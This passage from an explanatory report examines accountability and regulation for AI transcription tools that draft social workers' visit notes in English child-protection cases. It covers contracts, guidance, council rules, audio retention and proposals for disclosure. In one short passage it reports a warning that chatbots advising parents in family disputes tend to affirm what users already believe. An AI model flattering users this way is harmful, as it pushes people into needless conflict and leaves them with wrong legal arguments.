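A supplier normally acts as the council's processor, meaning it handles personal data on the council's instructions. East Sussex County Council, for example, tells families that AI suppliers keep information only for as long as the council instructs. The supplier has its own legal duties, especially to keep the data secure, but the duty of accuracy falls mainly on the council.

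The supplier must also deliver what its contract with the council promises. But a promise about average accuracy would be little help, because a tool could meet the 98% transcription accuracy that Beam reports and still produce the sentence about Ms K. She is not a party to the contract, and commercial contracts commonly exclude claims by outsiders. In practice, she can ask the council to use its contractual rights to get the tool's logs, find out what went wrong and have the supplier fix it.

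Families would find it even harder to hold the underlying models' developers responsible. Newcastle's version of Magic Notes uses technology from Deepgram and OpenAI, and a family there would have no contract with either company. The UK has no general AI law that would give them a claim. The legal safeguards for automated decisions would not help, because they apply only when no human is meaningfully involved.

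Model makers may also have told customers not to use their products for such serious purposes. Dr Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, gives an example in a report on private technology in family justice for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. She points out that judges use Copilot even though Microsoft has advised against using it "in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights" (reported in Hilborne, 2026, *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*).

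Byrom was writing about judges, but social workers also use Copilot, and a visit note that helps a council prove the threshold could affect a mother's rights. Microsoft may have meant decisions and not notes, but a council that adapted Copilot for child protection records would find it hard to blame Microsoft for the result.

### National rules and guidance

No binding rule deals specifically with AI-drafted notes in care proceedings. Social workers and councils must apply general duties about accurate records, personal data and truthful evidence. Most of the material on AI is advice or research.

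The most important recent document is *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, which the Department for Education published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November 2026. It covers children's and adults' services in England and comes with a quick guide for practitioners. Councils must follow statutory guidance unless they have a good reason not to, but this guidance is non-statutory, so they have more freedom to depart from it. A council that ignored it could still find that hard to justify to an ombudsman.

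The Department of Health and Social Care called the guidance "a single national reference point" and listed governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight among its subjects. The departments' announcement does not mention court evidence or audio retention. The departments describe the guidance as a foundation they expect to add to.

In its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, the Department for Education acknowledged that it had "limited information" about how councils used the technology. It also paid for groups of practitioners who, between June and October, compared their experiences, according to Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026). That report says that thousands of social workers and managers across the UK now use AI tools every day, while the trade association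 techUK told the department that AI in children's social care was still at an early, exploratory stage. Both descriptions could be right if note-taking has spread much faster than other uses.

The November guidance is easy to confuse with other documents. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published in September, is for organisations that provide care to adults. The earlier report by Research in Practice for the Department for Education concerns children's case records, but it is research rather than guidance. The project behind it produced no resources on AI for children's social workers because the technology was changing too quickly. English guidance does not apply in Wales, where Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* includes advice on buying AI and using it responsibly.

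BASW, the professional association, has guidance on generative AI. Under its code of ethics, social workers should also keep accurate records and specify the source of their information. Specifying the source is useful in an AI-drafted note because the social worker would have to separate what she remembered Ms K saying from what she had only read in the draft. But BASW is not the regulator and cannot stop anyone from practising.

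The judiciary's guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, is for judges and their staff, who remain personally responsible for anything produced in their names. It warns that people can use AI to forge text, images and video, but this warning does not cover an AI error that a social worker approves in good faith. In October 2026 the judiciary added a position statement that AI can support the work of the courts but cannot replace judges' decisions, Scottish Legal News reported. Following both documents would not necessarily stop a judge from relying on a false visit note.

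| Document | Is it binding? | Does it cover children's social work? | Court evidence or audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Work England's standards | Yes, on registered social workers in England | Yes | Accurate records, but no rule on keeping audio |
| Data protection law | Yes, on councils and suppliers | Yes | Applies to audio, but sets no fixed period |
| Joint guidance, 20 November 2026 | No | Yes, in England | Announcement mentions neither |
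| Adult care guidance, 29 September 2026 | No | No | Not about children's cases |
| Research in Practice's report | No | Yes | Sets no rules |
| BASW's code of ethics | Not as law | Yes | Accurate records that give their sources |
| Judicial guidance, October 2025 | Not on social workers or parents | Only when a case reaches court | Warns of forged evidence |

Social Work England could change the position in the first row of the table by updating its standards to reflect the use of AI. Its researchers recommended that it consider doing so, and it endorsed their recommendations and said it would work out how to respond. A short addition could require social workers to record when a tool has drafted a note and when they checked it. Unlike the November guidance, this would bind every registered social worker in England. It would also put more of the burden on individuals, although many of the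 causes of errors lie with their employers.

### Local rules

National bodies have not settled these questions, so the rules depend on where a family lives. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute found no clear consensus on using the tools in statutory settings. Some councils bar them from statutory work, while others allow them if a social worker reviews the draft. Some police forces refuse to allow them in joint meetings, so a social worker who uses a tool for home visits may have to take notes by hand when discussing the same child with the police.

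A ban on using AI transcription tools in statutory work would have covered the visit to Ms K on 3 March, because the council was already making section 47 enquiries. But if the social worker had visited a month earlier to offer help with the baby's sleep, the tool could have been used, and a false sentence from that visit could have ended up in the same court bundle. Councils can't reliably tell in advance which conversations will become evidence.

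Respondents told the regulator's researchers that some employers prohibited AI during face-to-face work, while others promoted it for home visits. Wokingham Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) lists voice-to-text software for writing assessments among current uses.

Bans are hard to enforce. In Social Work England's spring 2025 survey of 155 social workers, 40% had used AI with direction from their employer and 24% had used generative AI without it. The survey is too small to give a reliable national figure, but some focus group participants described colleagues putting personal information into publicly available chatbots, which is worse for families than using an approved tool covered by a contract. A council that bans the tools without reducing the paperwork may no longer know how staff use them.

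Local rules also differ on what staff should do with the recording. Cheshire West and Chester Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* sets automatic deletion at 90 days but calls it best practice to delete the recording manually as soon as the worker has pasted the relevant information. In children's services, East Sussex County Council deletes recordings, transcripts and drafts once staff have made the permanent record. A social worker who follows either rule could delete the recording on the day of the visit.

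### JUSTICE's discussions and the suppliers

JUSTICE's proposed system-wide discussions would start with the problem these local rules create. A judge can't order a council to preserve a recording before there is a case, and a council doesn't know what a judge will want a year later. If judges, social workers, regulators and families agreed on a standard, councils could follow it from the first visit. This is probably the best route to a common rule on audio, but it could be slow. As Legal Futures reported it, the proposal has no deadline and no one named to run the discussions.

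Lefley had good reason to doubt that suppliers would change their designs unprompted. Councils buy the tools to save time, so suppliers have little commercial reason to add features for parents' lawyers, even though parents suffer if the output contains fabrications.

Suppliers do, however, have a reason to help social workers check their drafts. System C's *AI in social care* describes a tool that lets practitioners trace a summary back to excerpts from the transcript. A council can set the tool to keep the transcript in the record, which in Ms K's case would have preserved the broken phrase "I just want it to stop not be here". But the system removes the recording when the social worker finalises the form, so nobody could discover afterwards that the transcript was also wrong.

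Councils could set stricter terms when they buy or renew a tool, such as requiring the supplier to mark gaps in the audio, keep the first draft and let the council preserve a disputed recording. A small council may not have much influence over a large supplier, but a group of councils using the same contract would.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to make councils publish their use of these tools through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, Social Work Today reported. This is a standard form in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, its uses and its risks. Newcastle has published a useful record, in which it names the speech recogniser and acknowledges the risk to people with strong accents. A solicitor could find out from a register that Ms K's council used such a tool, though not whether the tool drafted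 the note of 3 March.

The institute's proposal to mark AI-assisted records would answer that question. The mark would be most useful if it also gave the date of the social worker's review and listed any earlier versions that survive. A bare "AI-assisted" label would soon appear on almost every note, and readers would stop noticing it. Marking records could also encourage a dishonest parent to blame the software for a true note. That is a real drawback, but hiding the tool's role would be unfair to honest parents and would only delay the argument until someone asked whether AI had been used.

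To find out how often the tools make mistakes, which neither a register nor a label would reveal, the institute proposes extending government pilots to more settings and creating a What Works Centre for AI in Public Services to collect and share evidence. The institute found councils' current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer.

The courts have a similar problem with unevaluated AI tools. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* reports that Dr Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge found 45 AI tools in use or development across civil and family justice and advice services, only seven of which had a public evaluation. The count was of justice and advice tools, so it provides little direct evidence about councils' transcription tools.

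A national centre would cost less than having more than 150 English councils with children's services each run the same tests. Some people worry more about delay than cost, because a supplier might replace the model inside a tool before a two-year study of it appeared. The centre could deal with this by testing every new version on the same set of recordings, made with actors and real accents. These tests would not measure how carefully social workers check drafts, so the centre would still need studies in working teams.

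The institute also asked for guidance on AI in statutory processes, and for councils to define what they want a tool to achieve before they buy it. If a council's stated aims include accurate records as well as less time typing, it has a reason to measure accuracy afterwards.

### Declaring AI use in court

In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended a more direct rule requiring people to declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements as well as expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use”* (2026). The family courts have their own rules, but if they adopted a similar one, it would apply to council social workers, who currently have no equivalent of an expert's duty to disclose other people's involvement.

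A declaration about AI use should cover the records on which a witness statement relies, as well as the statement itself. Otherwise, Ms K's social worker could truthfully declare that she wrote her statement without AI, even though its most important sentence came from a note drafted by an AI tool. Covering the records would mean more work for council lawyers and could lead to arguments about AI in cases where nobody disputes what was said. Courts could limit any resulting delay by asking for details only when a party challenges a particular passage.

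### Byrom's report on private technology

Byrom's report is broader, examining the growing use of privately owned technology in family justice, and recommends improving governance, transparency and consumer protection, according to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*. She argues that the government and the courts service have come to rely on private companies through "delegation by default", without deliberately deciding to. She considers the resulting "patchwork of protections" wholly inadequate.

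That description fits social work tools quite well, although the findings Hilborne reported are mainly about courts and court users. Ms K's protection is spread across a professional regulator, data protection law, a complaints procedure and a contract she can't enforce. Better governance could make one organisation responsible for checking that these protections work together, but that alone would not recover a deleted recording.

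Byrom also warns that chatbots advising people in family disputes tend to affirm what those people already believe, which can make them less willing to compromise. If a parent asks about a disputed note, a chatbot may confidently encourage them to fight over a trivial error or give them a legal argument that is wrong. Byrom says there is currently no redress for this risk because general-purpose chatbots fall outside the regulation of legal services.

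According to Byrom, earlier court projects favoured technology that the public sector built and owned. The government's own transcription tool, Minute, shows that this is still possible, though a public tool can make the same mistakes as a commercial one. Byrom lists tight budgets and the underperformance of the £1bn court reform programme among the reasons for the move to private providers. Councils are also short of money, and customised AI tools already cost more than many care providers can afford, according to Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*.

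### Added work for social workers

Every safeguard takes some of the time that councils bought the tools to save. If sending a note to the family, logging their reply and recording the review took five minutes, that would use half of the 10 minutes per meeting that officials assumed the probation service's tool would save. Social workers could easily spare the time if the real saving is several hours a week, as some councils report. Software could also record the review date and keep the earlier draft automatically.

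A council could begin with the notes most likely to matter in court, such as those from section 47 enquiries or any that attribute suicidal thoughts, violence or an admission to a parent. Before approving such a note, the social worker would replay the relevant passage, which in Ms K's case was about half a minute of a baby screaming, and record that she had done so.
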